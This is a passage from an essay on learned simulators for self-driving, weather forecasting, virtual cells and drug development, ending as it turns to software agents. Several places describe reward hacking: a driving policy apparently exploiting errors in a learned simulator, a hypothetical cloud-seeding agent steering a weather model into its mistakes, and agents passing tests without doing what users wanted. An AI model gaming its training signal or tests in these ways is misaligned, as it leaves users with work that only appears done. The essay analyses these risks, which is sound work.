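| SUMO, a rule-based simulator | 2024 | 0.65 |
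| VBD, an imitation model | 2025 | 0.72 |
| SMART-R1, imitation plus reinforcement learning | 2025 | 0.79 |

The SUMO score comes from *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025), and the 2025 scores come from a July comparison in *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026). Road users that stand still score as much as 0.50 because they rarely hit anything or leave the road. SMART-R1 scores 0.92 for keeping to the map and 0.81 for interactions, but only 0.49 for matching speeds and accelerations.

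A higher score doesn't always mean better simulated people. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues raised Gigaflow's score by about 0.02 just by adding random noise to everyone's position, which imitated errors in the recordings. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) found that in about 6% of scenes, noise in the recording makes a car appear to hit the road edge or something similar, so simulated drivers who avoid the collision lose points. The organisers had said they planned to revise this part of the scoring.

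A more basic limitation is that each recording contains only one outcome. A model can reproduce how people behaved around a careful car and still be wrong about how they would respond to a pushy one. More recordings of careful driving wouldn't reveal the error, as with the leaning robot, where two simulators fitted the same record.

### Simulators that generate camera images

Gigaflow's agents receive the positions of other road users, but a real car must infer them from sensor data. Developers therefore also train simulators on video and sensor recordings to generate what the car's sensors would detect.

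*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a simulator of this kind based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional scenes. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce matching camera images and *lidar* data, which are distances measured with laser pulses. Because Genie 3 had already learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, the simulator can generate scenes that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road.

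Engineers can change how the car drives in a scene, for example to see whether it could safely have gone ahead where it originally gave way. They can also change the road layout, the traffic signals and the behaviour of other road users, or use a written description to change the time of day or weather or create a completely new scene. The simulator can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have received.

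Waymo calls the results hyper-realistic but supports this with example videos, not measurements. Researchers have proposed various ways to measure realism. *WorldLens* (2026), for example, runs image classifiers on generated pedestrians and vehicles and uses the classifiers' confidence as one of its scores. That score measures whether a generated pedestrian looks like a pedestrian, but not whether it steps into the road when a real one would.

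Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, argues for a stricter test that compares how the same vehicle drives in a simulated scenario and in an identical real one, because overall statistics can match even when individual drives do not. This is practical for a motorway merge but not for a tornado, where there is no real drive to compare. Realism is therefore hardest to check in rare events, for which developers most need a simulator.

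### Speed against accuracy

Detailed physics is slow to compute. In *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning*, Gu, Chitta and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a policy to keep a car on its planned path when the road changes from dry asphalt to ice. BeamNG, a simulator that models tyre grip and the car's deforming body in detail, ran at only about two steps a second. At that rate, the 150 million training steps they wanted would take 2.4 years.

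They got round this by training a fast copy:

1. A person drove in BeamNG for eight hours, on asphalt and on ice.
2. A neural network learned from this record to predict the car's next movement.
3. The policy practised in a simulator that used those predictions, at about 6,000 steps a second, and finished in seven hours.
4. The finished policy drove in BeamNG again, without further training.

Gu and colleagues compared three kinds of copy on asphalt. The last column gives the average change in steering from one step to the next, on a scale from −1 to 1, when the policy drove in BeamNG. Lower values mean smoother steering.

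| Copy of BeamNG | Prediction error after one second | Change in steering |
|---|---|---|
| Simple car model that can't skid | 0.54 m | 0.018 |
| Physics equations with learned tyre properties | 0.33 m | 0.007 |
| Transformer without built-in physics | 0.21 m | 0.034 |

The most accurate predictor, a transformer, produced the driving policy with the jerkiest motion. Gu and colleagues suggest that the policy exploited small errors in the transformer's predictions, but they did not test this explanation. If they are right, this is an example of strong search finding a simulator's mistakes.

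Training on more surfaces also helped. On a track with seven ice patches, a policy trained only on asphalt covered 40% of the lap on average before losing control. When trained on both surfaces with the same type of copy, it covered 83%. But BeamNG is itself a simulator, so these results show that a fast copy can replace a slow simulator. They don't show that either one matches a real icy road.

### What real roads still provide

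Waymo reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. Compared with human drivers in the same cities, the cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million of Waymo's miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

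These figures are much stronger evidence of safety than any score in a simulator, because real people reacted to the cars. But the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and deaths are too rare for a precise comparison with human drivers. At roughly the US average of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause only about three in 270 million miles.

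Road data also arrives too late for deciding whether a new software version is safe to release. Waymo calls its crash statistics "retrospective validation" and uses a separate safety review to judge readiness. Simulation can help before release by creating dangerous situations on demand. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from the truck developer PlusAI, gives this reason for using self-play, since a person can drive for years without meeting a particular hazard.

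So far, developers have mostly used simulation to get more out of road data, not to replace it. Gigaflow comes closest to replacing it, because its policy learned to drive without human examples, but only in simulators. Cornelisse and colleagues combined half an hour of human driving with about 63 years of simulated practice, and Waymo can turn one recorded drive into many variants. Waymo says its software has driven billions of miles in simulation, but the company still introduces new cars and new kinds of road through real driving. In July 2026, it was testing its software in a new model, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board.

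## Weather forecasting

One reply to premise 4 is that if a lack of accurate simulators is the obstacle, AI can build them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has conjectured that learning algorithms can model any pattern found in nature. Weather is a good test of this reply because learned simulators already compete with hand-built ones in daily forecasting. It is also a favourable test, because physicists know the main equations, decades of records cover the whole globe, and forecasters soon find out whether they were right.

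### Two ways to step the weather forward

A traditional model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and stores the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity in each cell. It uses physical equations to compute how these numbers change over the next few minutes, then repeats the calculation from the new state. One small part of it covers temperature $T$ carried along by a wind of speed $u$ in direction $x$:

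$$\frac{\partial T}{\partial t} = -u\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial x}$$

If the air is 1 degree cooler for every 100 km further west, a west wind of 10 metres per second cools a place by 0.36 degrees an hour. Many clouds and gusts are smaller than a grid cell, so developers approximate their average effect with separate formulas, and these formulas are a major source of error.

A learned model replaces all this with a neural network $N$:

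$$x(t+\Delta t) = N(x(t))$$

Here $x(t)$ is the state of the whole atmosphere, and the step $\Delta t$ is usually 6 to 24 hours. The network trains on pairs of successive states from about 40 years of records. To forecast further ahead, it uses its own output as the next input (Lang and Magnusson, *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, 2025). A ten-day forecast in 6-hour steps takes 40 passes through the network.

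Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, was one of the first learned models to beat the best single physics-based forecast on most measures. GenCast, which followed in December 2024, produces an *ensemble*, a set of different forecasts that can be used to estimate probabilities.

### What forecasters run in 2026

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose physics model is widely considered the best in the world, now runs a learned model beside it. It upgraded both on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that the learned model, AIFS, has errors 5 to 15% lower than the physics model's for most variables up to 15 days ahead. AIFS produces a ten-day global forecast in minutes on graphics processors (*Beyond Resolution*, 2025), and ECMWF (2025) estimates that making a forecast takes about a thousandth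 of the energy the physics model uses. The physics model still provides finer detail, with grid cells 9 km wide compared with 31 km for AIFS.

The gains are larger for tropical cyclones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a Google DeepMind system. Its five-day forecasts of a storm's position had an average error of 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The physics-based ensemble was that accurate only up to about 3.75 days ahead, so the learned system gives about 30 hours more warning. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center began using it during the 2025 season.

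### The physics inside the data

The standard training record, ERA5, is a reconstruction of the atmosphere since 1979, because nobody has measured the temperature and wind in every cell every hour. To produce it, ECMWF ran a physics model forward a few hours at a time, each time adjusting the model's state towards the available observations. If the model gives 20 degrees at a weather station, the thermometer reads 22, and both are equally reliable, the reconstruction uses 21. Far from any instrument, it relies mostly on the physics model.

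People had to build a good simulator by hand before AI could learn a better one. The learned model can surpass the physics model because observations repeatedly reduce the physics model's errors in the training record. A network trained on the corrected states can learn to avoid some of those errors.

AIFS also depends on the physics system every day, because each forecast starts from that system's latest estimate of the current weather. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that when ECMWF changed how it produces this estimate, the first version's surface temperature errors grew by up to 20%. They fixed most of the problem by training the new version on several months of the new estimates. The thousandfold energy saving excludes the energy used to prepare the forecast's starting point. *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation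 Prediction* (Pinnington, 2026) describes models ECMWF is also developing that forecast directly from observations.

Learned models also inherit errors in the record. ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested a Google model trained first on ERA5 and then on ECMWF's more recent estimates. It predicted storm positions better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 but underestimated their peak winds.

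WeatherNext Cyclones largely overcame this by also training on a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. The database takes up about 10 megabytes, compared with 20 terabytes for the global record. After training on both, the system predicted wind speeds more accurately than a specialised American physics model with a much finer grid. As with Swift's residual models, a small amount of the right real data corrected a large simulated record.

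### The missing cyclones

A physics model applies the same equations to a storm of any strength, but a learned model may fail on storms stronger than any in its training data. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing the strongest storms from the training data. A "gray swan" is a physically possible event that is missing from the record.

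They trained versions of FourCastNet, an early learned model, on different data:

- the full record from 1979 to 2015;
- the record without any moment when air pressure somewhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5;
- a record of the same reduced size that kept those cyclones and lost other moments at random.

The researchers trained five copies of the model on each dataset and tested them on 20 storms of about Category 5, with pressures below 970 hPa (lower pressure means a stronger storm). The copies trained with strong cyclones forecast the storms' growth fairly well, while the pressures forecast by the copies trained without them barely went below 980 hPa. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 140 km/h in a day, all the forecasts from the copies trained without strong cyclones predicted that the storm would weaken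 at first. Removing data at random had done little harm, so the smaller amount of data can't explain the failure.

All versions scored about equally well on global weather, so a developer looking only at average accuracy would have missed the problem. A forecaster would have had no warning either, because the output looked like a normal forecast of a moderate storm.

Removing strong cyclones in only one ocean from the training data harmed the forecasts much less. A version trained without any from the western Pacific still forecast intense storms there, apparently because it had learned from those in the Atlantic and elsewhere. Strong storms outside the tropics can have pressures just as low, but they did not help because they get their energy differently.

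The same mechanism may explain successful forecasts of heavy rain in Dubai. In April 2024, an average of 60 millimetres fell in 12 hours over a 100-km square around the city. GraphCast and AIFS predicted over 50 millimetres five days ahead, although the most in their training data for that area was 33 millimetres. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute these forecasts to similar storms of equal or greater strength elsewhere in the training data. They found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms. Their evidence is less direct than that from the cyclone experiment, because they did not retrain the models from scratch without the similar storms.

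### Record-breaking weather

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied cases from 2018 and 2020 in which temperature or wind broke the local record for the month. ECMWF's physics model beat GraphCast and two other learned models on these events at nearly all forecast ranges. The learned models also fell further short when the record was broken by a larger margin. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

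The comparison is flawed, though, because those learned models train to minimize squared error, which rewards forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a town's record is 40 degrees, and tomorrow has an even chance of reaching 36 or 42. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 39. Such a forecast never predicts a record and is 3 degrees too low whenever one occurs, even though it is based on the exact odds. A single run of a physics model would give something like 36 or 42. An ensemble avoids the problem because half its members predict 42.

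*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared ensembles. It used the Brier score, the average of $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability of an event and $o$ is 1 if it happens and 0 if not. For heat records three days ahead in 2022, GenCast scored 21% better than the physics ensemble, and the newer WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better. Depending on the forecast range, 39 to 45% of records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2. With a simple statistical correction, the physics ensemble missed as few records as WeatherNext 2, but it predicted too many.

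The advantage also extends well past the old records. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four learned ensembles on records broken by increasing margins. Their lead over the physics ensemble grew with the margin for heat, partly because the physics ensemble predicted too many extreme records, but shrank for wind. Even the models that Zhang and colleagues tested look better in a fairer comparison. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrated every forecast in the same way and found that GraphCast and another of the learned models were more informative than the physics model in most settings.

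Reconstructions of the same year's weather disagree about which records were broken. Wessel and colleagues compared ERA5 with ECMWF's more recent reconstruction. ERA5 contained 622,799 record-breaking cases and the newer one 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. The learned ensembles clearly outperformed the physics ensemble when scored against the newer reconstruction, on which they had trained, but not consistently when scored against ERA5. At 5,778 weather stations, their scores for records were 7 to 19% better than the physics ensemble's, which is the best evidence that the advantage is real.

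These results don't refute the cyclone experiment. London's 40-degree heat in 2022 was a record there, but such temperatures are common in Seville, so a learned model's training data could have included similar heat from elsewhere. The averaging problem can't explain why FourCastNet failed when trained without strong cyclones, because the copies trained on the full data had the same objective and did much better. But FourCastNet is an old model, and the experiment covers only one kind of storm. It is still unknown whether the best current ensembles could forecast a storm stronger than any of its kind in the record.

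### Pinball and the limit set by chaos

Even an exact simulator may not predict far ahead. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, illustrates this with a simplified game of pinball. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, following simple geometric rules.

Suppose the ball's path is off by a small distance $d$ when it hits a disk of radius $R$. It strikes the curved surface at a slightly different point, where the angle of the surface differs by at least $d/R$. The ball therefore bounces off in a direction that is wrong by at least twice that angle. By the time it has travelled a distance $L$ to the next disk, the error has grown to at least

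$$d' = \frac{2L}{R}\,d$$

If the disks have a radius of 2 cm and are 5 cm apart, each bounce multiplies the error by 5. An initial error of $10^{-10}$ metres, about the width of an atom, grows to $5^{12} \times 10^{-10}$ metres, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. That is more than the disk's radius, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk.

Better measurement helps only a little in pinball. If a camera locates the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre, the error in its predicted position reaches 2 cm after three or four bounces. Measuring a million times more precisely adds fewer than nine bounces. The simulator is already exact, and the error comes from not knowing exactly where the ball starts. More computing power can't supply that information, although *Reinforcement learning, deterministic chaos, and scaling simulation* suggests that it might overcome chaos if the amount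 grew exponentially with the precision.

An agent may still be able to play pinball well. AI Impacts points out that professional players catch the ball with the flippers and aim for ramps that return it to them, which keeps the ball away from the chaotic part of the board.

The atmosphere is harder to predict than the pinball in one respect, because its smallest disturbances grow fastest. If the first halving of the initial error added a day to the useful forecast, and each further halving added half as much as the one before, better measurements could never add more than two days. Meteorologists usually put the limit for predicting day-to-day weather at about two weeks. ECMWF says that forecasting average conditions three or four weeks ahead remains very challenging.

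### Whether learned models can see further

Learned models have extended forecasts by about a day at a given accuracy. For cyclones, that is roughly what physics models gained in the previous decade. This brings forecasts closer to the limit of predictability but doesn't show that they can pass it.

Most learned models lack the rapid growth of tiny errors known as the *butterfly effect*. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) made very small changes to the starting weather. In physics models, the resulting differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In most of the learned models, they grew slowly, at the same rate as larger differences. Learned models could also run in reverse. One predicted the weather up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Physics equations quickly break down when run backwards.

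Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast motions, so the network learns their average effect on large weather systems without the rapid errors that come from simulating each one. They tested the idea on a set of equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained on all the variables at the finest time step reproduced something like the butterfly effect, but its errors on the slow variables were about seven times as large as those of a network trained on the slow variables alone with longer steps.

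The same researchers found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, a learned model with several versions. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and the version with hourly steps for only 2.0. This comparison is less clear, because the hourly version makes 24 times as many predictions, each of which can add an error. Still, the two experiments suggest that making a learned simulator more faithful to the atmosphere's behaviour can make it worse at forecasting. The meaning of simulator accuracy therefore depends on the simulator's purpose. A model that suppresses small disturbances may forecast next week's weather very well but mislead researchers studying how storms begin.

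### Forecasting without actions

Weather forecasting involves no agent. The network predicts the next state of the atmosphere, and its predictions don't change the real weather, so no policy learns to exploit the simulator's errors. The success of learned models therefore shows that AI can build an accurate predictor from good records of past weather, but not that an agent could safely train inside one.

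The risk that an agent will exploit errors in a weather model depends on what the agent controls. An agent that chose where to seed clouds could steer the simulated weather into states where the model is wrong, and training would reward it for any error that produced rain. An agent that schedules maintenance at a wind farm can't steer the simulated wind in this way.

*Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) used a learned weather model to search for small changes to the starting weather that would have made Hurricane Fiona of 2022 more dangerous. The real storm moved north over the Atlantic. The search found changes that turned it west into the US coast, like Hurricane Sandy in 2012, with a central pressure over 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. Simulated storms like this could help emergency planners, but the same search could also find storms that exist only because the model is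 wrong, and there is no real storm to compare them with.

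## Cells and drugs

Nobody has equations for a human cell as good as the ones weather forecasters had long before they had learned models. A *virtual cell* would be a simulator that predicts how a cell's state changes after an intervention, such as turning down a gene or adding a drug. An agent could then use it to search for treatments.

Researchers usually describe a cell's state by the activity of its roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, measured by counting the RNA copied from each gene. In an experiment called Perturb-seq, they use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn a different gene up or down in each group of cells, then count the RNA in every cell. Counting destroys the cells, so researchers compare group averages rather than the same cell before and after the change.

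The general form of the missing equations is easy to write down:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = f_i(x_1,\dots,x_n,u) - k_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the amount of RNA from gene $i$, $k_i$ is how fast that RNA breaks down, $u$ is the intervention, and $f_i$ is how fast the cell makes new copies. The difficult term is $f_i$, which depends on how tightly the DNA is packed, which proteins are attached to it and what signals the cell has received. Even if a single number could describe each gene's effect on each other gene, there would be 400 million numbers to measure. In 2012 Jonathan Karr and colleagues simulated a whole bacterium with 525 genes, using 28 separate models and about 1,900 measured quantities. Developers of virtual human cells instead train neural networks on experimental data.

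### Seven models against addition

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested seven such networks in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (2025). Five were *foundation models*, which researchers had first trained on large collections of unaltered cells, hoping the models would learn how genes depend on one another. The other two were GEARS, which also uses a database of gene functions, and CPA.

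One test used leukaemia cells in which researchers had activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The networks trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs. The main baseline added the effects of the two single genes on a logarithmic scale. If activating gene A doubles the RNA from a third gene and activating gene B quadruples it, the baseline predicts that activating both will increase it eightfold. This baseline uses no data on pairs, yet every network had a substantially larger error.

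Addition can't predict *interactions*, the cases where a pair's effect is larger or smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. The full data contained 5,035 of these out of a possible 124,000. None of the networks found them better than a second baseline, which always predicts that nothing changes. That baseline finds any only because it flags a gene whenever the sum is large, and in those cases the actual effect is often smaller than the sum. The networks also mostly predicted effects smaller than the sum. They rarely predicted larger ones, and were seldom right when they did.

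Another test asked for the effects of turning down genes that the networks had never seen anyone alter. One baseline was the average result of all the alterations in the training data. A slightly better-informed one was a linear model, which predicts the activity of gene $i$ after alteration $j$ as

$$\hat y_{ij} = b_i + g_i^{\top} W p_j$$

where $b_i$ is that average, $g_i$ is a list of ten numbers describing the measured gene, $p_j$ is a list of ten describing the alteration, and $W$ is a table of 100 fitted numbers. No network consistently beat either baseline.

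The best method was the same linear model with $p_j$ taken from experiments on a different type of cell. If two genes had similar effects when turned down in retinal cells, the model predicts that they will also have similar effects in leukaemia cells. Pretraining the networks on data from unaltered cells helped only slightly, which suggests that they were limited more by a shortage of intervention data than by their size.

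Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the networks' developers to check the code, but they used only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines. Other studies have found similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, a study from the drug company Pfizer, report that a simple baseline outperformed the best deep-learning methods. In *Systema*, which covers ten datasets, simple averages did about as well as three established networks. A related task is to predict how a new group of cells will respond to a treatment, given how other cells responded to it. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports that a method without a neural network matched or beat deep models on this task.

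### Whether the metric is to blame

Defenders of the networks reply that the usual error measures are misleading. Most genes barely respond to most interventions. *AI Scientists for Building Virtual-Cell Models* (2025) points out that scores averaged over all genes mainly reflect abundant genes that hardly vary, so they can overstate how well a model predicts the effects of a particular intervention. A baseline that ignores the intervention can score very well for the same reason.

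Squared error can also hide useful information in a network's predictions. Suppose a gene rises by 1 after half of all interventions and falls by 1 after the other half. Always predicting the average, 0, gives a squared error of 1. A network that predicts the full change and gets the direction right 70% of the time has an error of 0 when it is right and 4 when it is wrong, or 1.2 on average. It scores worse than the baseline, though only its predictions contain any information about individual interventions. But if it predicted changes of 0.4 instead of 1, its error would fall to 0.84. A network with useful information can therefore beat the average by predicting small enough changes, so the metric only partly excuses a network that fails to do so.

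It also doesn't explain the whole result. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues got the same overall outcome when they used a correlation measure and when they scored only the genes that responded most. The test for interactions didn't reward predicting the average either. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, cites newer comparisons in which foundation models do better on some metrics and concludes that "the jury is still out". It advises choosing metrics by the intended use. A biologist who wants to know which 30 genes respond to a drug needs a different test from one who wants to know how much they respond.

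### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, tried to settle such questions with a public contest. For the 2025 round, it reduced the activity of 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells and asked entrants to predict results it had withheld. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes three scores: the average error over all genes, whether a model identified the genes that responded, and a "discrimination" score. A prediction earned credit for discrimination if the result it was meant to match was among the real results closest to it.

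Almost every model did worse than the baseline on average error. There was no penalty for this, so entrants could ignore average error and make their predictions as extreme as they liked.

Extreme predictions raised the discrimination score. Suppose turning down gene A really changes two other genes by $(2, -2)$, and turning down gene B changes them by $(0.5, 0.5)$. A timid prediction for A of $(0.5, -0.5)$ has both directions right. But its distance, adding up the differences, is 3 from A's result and only 1 from B's, so it matches the wrong one. Multiplied by 40, the prediction becomes $(20, -20)$. Its distance is now 36 from A and 40 from B, so it matches correctly even though both numbers are absurd. In general, when a prediction $p$ is multiplied by a large number $c$, its distance from a real result $t$ becomes

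$$\sum_i |c\,p_i - t_i| = c\sum_i |p_i| - \sum_i \operatorname{sign}(p_i)\,t_i$$

The first sum is the same for every real result, so only the directions affect the ranking.

In the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge, people rather than an agent did the reward hacking. lcmchris, a participant, writes that the discrimination score came to decide almost the whole contest. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reports that some entrants found that transforming random data could beat the top models. Arc replied that teams still needed real biological signal to identify the responding genes and reach the top places. Simple methods still did well. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes a model first published in 1970 that led for a while and finished 15th. The winning team told Arc that AI alone did not consistently beat statistical baselines.

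For 2026, Arc used six metrics and a harder task. Entrants saw only unaltered cells from each new cell line and had to predict how those cells would respond, according to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026). This task is closer to what biologists need, because many diseased or rare cells are hard to experiment on.

DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the DNA-sequencing company Illumina won the Arc virtual cell competition with a score of 0.44, and that the next six teams scored between 0.31 and 0.33. The leading teams whose methods are known started with results from real experiments in other cells and adjusted them. They could do this because other researchers had already reduced the activity of 298 of the 300 test genes in two well-studied cell lines.

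Illumina (2026) attributes the large lead to its Billion Cell Atlas, a collection of experiments on more than 200 cell lines. Better data is a plausible explanation, but two independent researchers took second place without private data. They cleaned and combined 222 public datasets, and narrowly beat a company with a foundation model trained on 37 million cells.

Arc's analysis found that the models mostly reproduced responses that different cells share. For the same gene, the leading models' predictions for different cell lines had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, compared with only 0.55 for the measured responses. Random measurement error makes real responses look less alike than they are, which may explain part of that difference. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said the models still add little to what measurements from another cell line show directly. The models also predicted too many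 effects. A real intervention in these tests typically changed a few dozen genes significantly, but Illumina's model predicted about 500.

The best result against a baseline came on 1 December 2026 in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues). CellGemma is a Google DeepMind language model trained on data from 564 million cells and then from 15,905 interventions. It predicts only how a response differs from the average one, much as Swift's residual models predicted only the simulator's errors. Repeated experiments don't agree perfectly, which limits how much signal any model can recover. Across 32 tests, CellGemma recovered 49% of the achievable signal, compared with 33% for predicting the average response and 31% for the best earlier model of similar breadth.

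CellGemma therefore captured about a quarter of what the average misses. The gain was small in some tests, such as the one on unseen genes in the 2025 challenge's stem cells, where its predictions had a correlation of 0.16 with the real changes, against 0.11 for the average. Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues also put the model to practical use, screening 15,000 compounds for ones that would make thyroid cancer cells display more of a protein that engineered immune cells attack. Some of the compounds they tested in the laboratory did this and helped the immune cells kill the cancer, although the effects varied between cell lines.

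### AlphaFold's route around simulation

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and its function depends on that shape. The direct way to predict the shape is to simulate the forces on every atom. Such simulations advance about two millionths of a billionth of a second per step, so simulating a protein that folds in a thousandth of a second takes about 500 billion steps. Small errors in the forces can also produce the wrong shape.

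DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's folded shape from existing data, without simulating the folding. It takes the protein's sequence and looks up related sequences from other species. If two distant positions in the chain tend to change together over evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network trained on structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of laboratory results, turns such clues into positions for the atoms. In a blind test in 2020, many of its predictions were about as accurate as experiments.

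AlphaFold is a clear counterexample to premise 4, because predicting protein structure didn't require an accurate simulator of folding. AlphaFold learned from experimentally measured structures instead, though these were expensive to obtain. According to GEN's *Virtual Cells Go Multiscale to Predict Complex Biology*, scientists have deposited over 253,000 structures in five decades, and the machine-learning researcher Tom Sercu says that nothing equivalent exists for cells.

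A model of cells also has to predict more outcomes than a model of proteins. Most protein sequences have one main structure, which different laboratories can confirm. A cell's response to a drug depends on the cell's type, the dose, the length of exposure and what the neighbouring cells are doing. Evolution has left related protein sequences that researchers can compare, but no equivalent set of related experiments on cells.

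### How much data a virtual cell needs

Alex Rives, head of science at the research organisation Biohub, says in Axios' *Zuckerberg-backed Biohub bets $500M on AI biology* (2026) that most current datasets cover about a billion cells and that Biohub hopes for at least ten times as many. Nobody has shown that ten billion cells would be enough.

Arc used about 1,000 cells for each gene it turned down. At that rate, turning down each of 20,000 genes takes 20 million cells, so a billion cells would cover 50 cell types. But those genes form 200 million pairs, and testing every pair in a single cell type would take 200 billion cells. Ten billion would cover 5% of the pairs, without varying doses or adding drugs. Measurement alone can't cover every combination, so the plan depends on models that generalize from the tested combinations to the rest. In 2025, simple addition did this better than the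 networks.

If Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues are right that records of unaltered cells help little, the number of cells also matters less than how they were altered. Newer projects reflect this. Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026) announces $1.8 billion from Biohub, US government agencies and technology companies, partly to record responses to interventions in far more cell types. The total appears to include more than $500 million that the government had already spent on existing data. Biohub (2026) assigns $100 million of its own $500 million to work outside Biohub and the rest to gathering data and inventing better ways to measure and alter cells.

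### Rentosertib

Even with a good virtual cell, most of the work of developing a drug would remain. Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. The company says this took about 18 months and ended in early 2021. The drug has been in safety studies and patient trials since then. *A Generative AI-Discovered TNIK Inhibitor for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a Chinese trial in which patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20. With about 18 patients in each group, chance could explain the difference.

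Insilico gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that usually precedes approval, on 9 September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, according to the company's announcement. Approval would then come around 2030, about nine years after the company had its molecule. Even if an AI had designed the molecule instantly, patients would get the drug only 18 months sooner.

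A better simulator could save much more by preventing failures. Arc says about 90% of drugs fail in clinical trials, because they don't work well enough or have unintended effects. At that rate, companies test about ten candidates for each one approved. If virtual cells raised the success rate to 20%, companies would need to test only five. More drugs would reach patients for the same money, but each successful drug would still spend as long in trials.

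Much of that time comes from the disease. Suppose untreated patients lose 200 millilitres of lung capacity a year and a drug halves the loss. After a year the two groups differ by 100 millilitres. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ when patients' results vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, a trial needs about

$$n = \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

patients in each group. With $\sigma$ at 250 millilitres, that is 100 patients. After only 12 weeks, the difference would be 23 millilitres, and the trial would need about 1,900 patients per group. Finding them takes time too. If 100 hospitals each enrol one suitable patient every two months, recruiting 3,800 takes more than six years, while recruiting 200 takes four months.

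A simulator of whole patients could shorten the wait somewhat. If it could pick out people who would lose 400 millilitres a year, the difference would reach 100 millilitres in six months. But the result would apply only to fast-declining patients, and a six-month trial would miss side effects that take a year to appear. Virtual cells are also a long way from virtual patients, because scarring involves many cell types over several years.

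Regulators require trials because nobody can yet reliably predict how a drug will affect people, and reviewing the results typically takes about a year in the United States. Regulators could in principle accept simulated evidence in place of some of the trial evidence. To be trusted for this, a simulator would have to predict the results of real trials before they ended, and each trial takes years.

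## Software and office work

A computer can run and test a program in seconds, whereas a drug trial takes years to give a result. Language-model agents that write code or fill in spreadsheets also act entirely through software, so developers can let them practise on the real programs or on copies. Scoring their work is harder, because an agent can pass every test without doing what the user wanted.

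### Practising on copies

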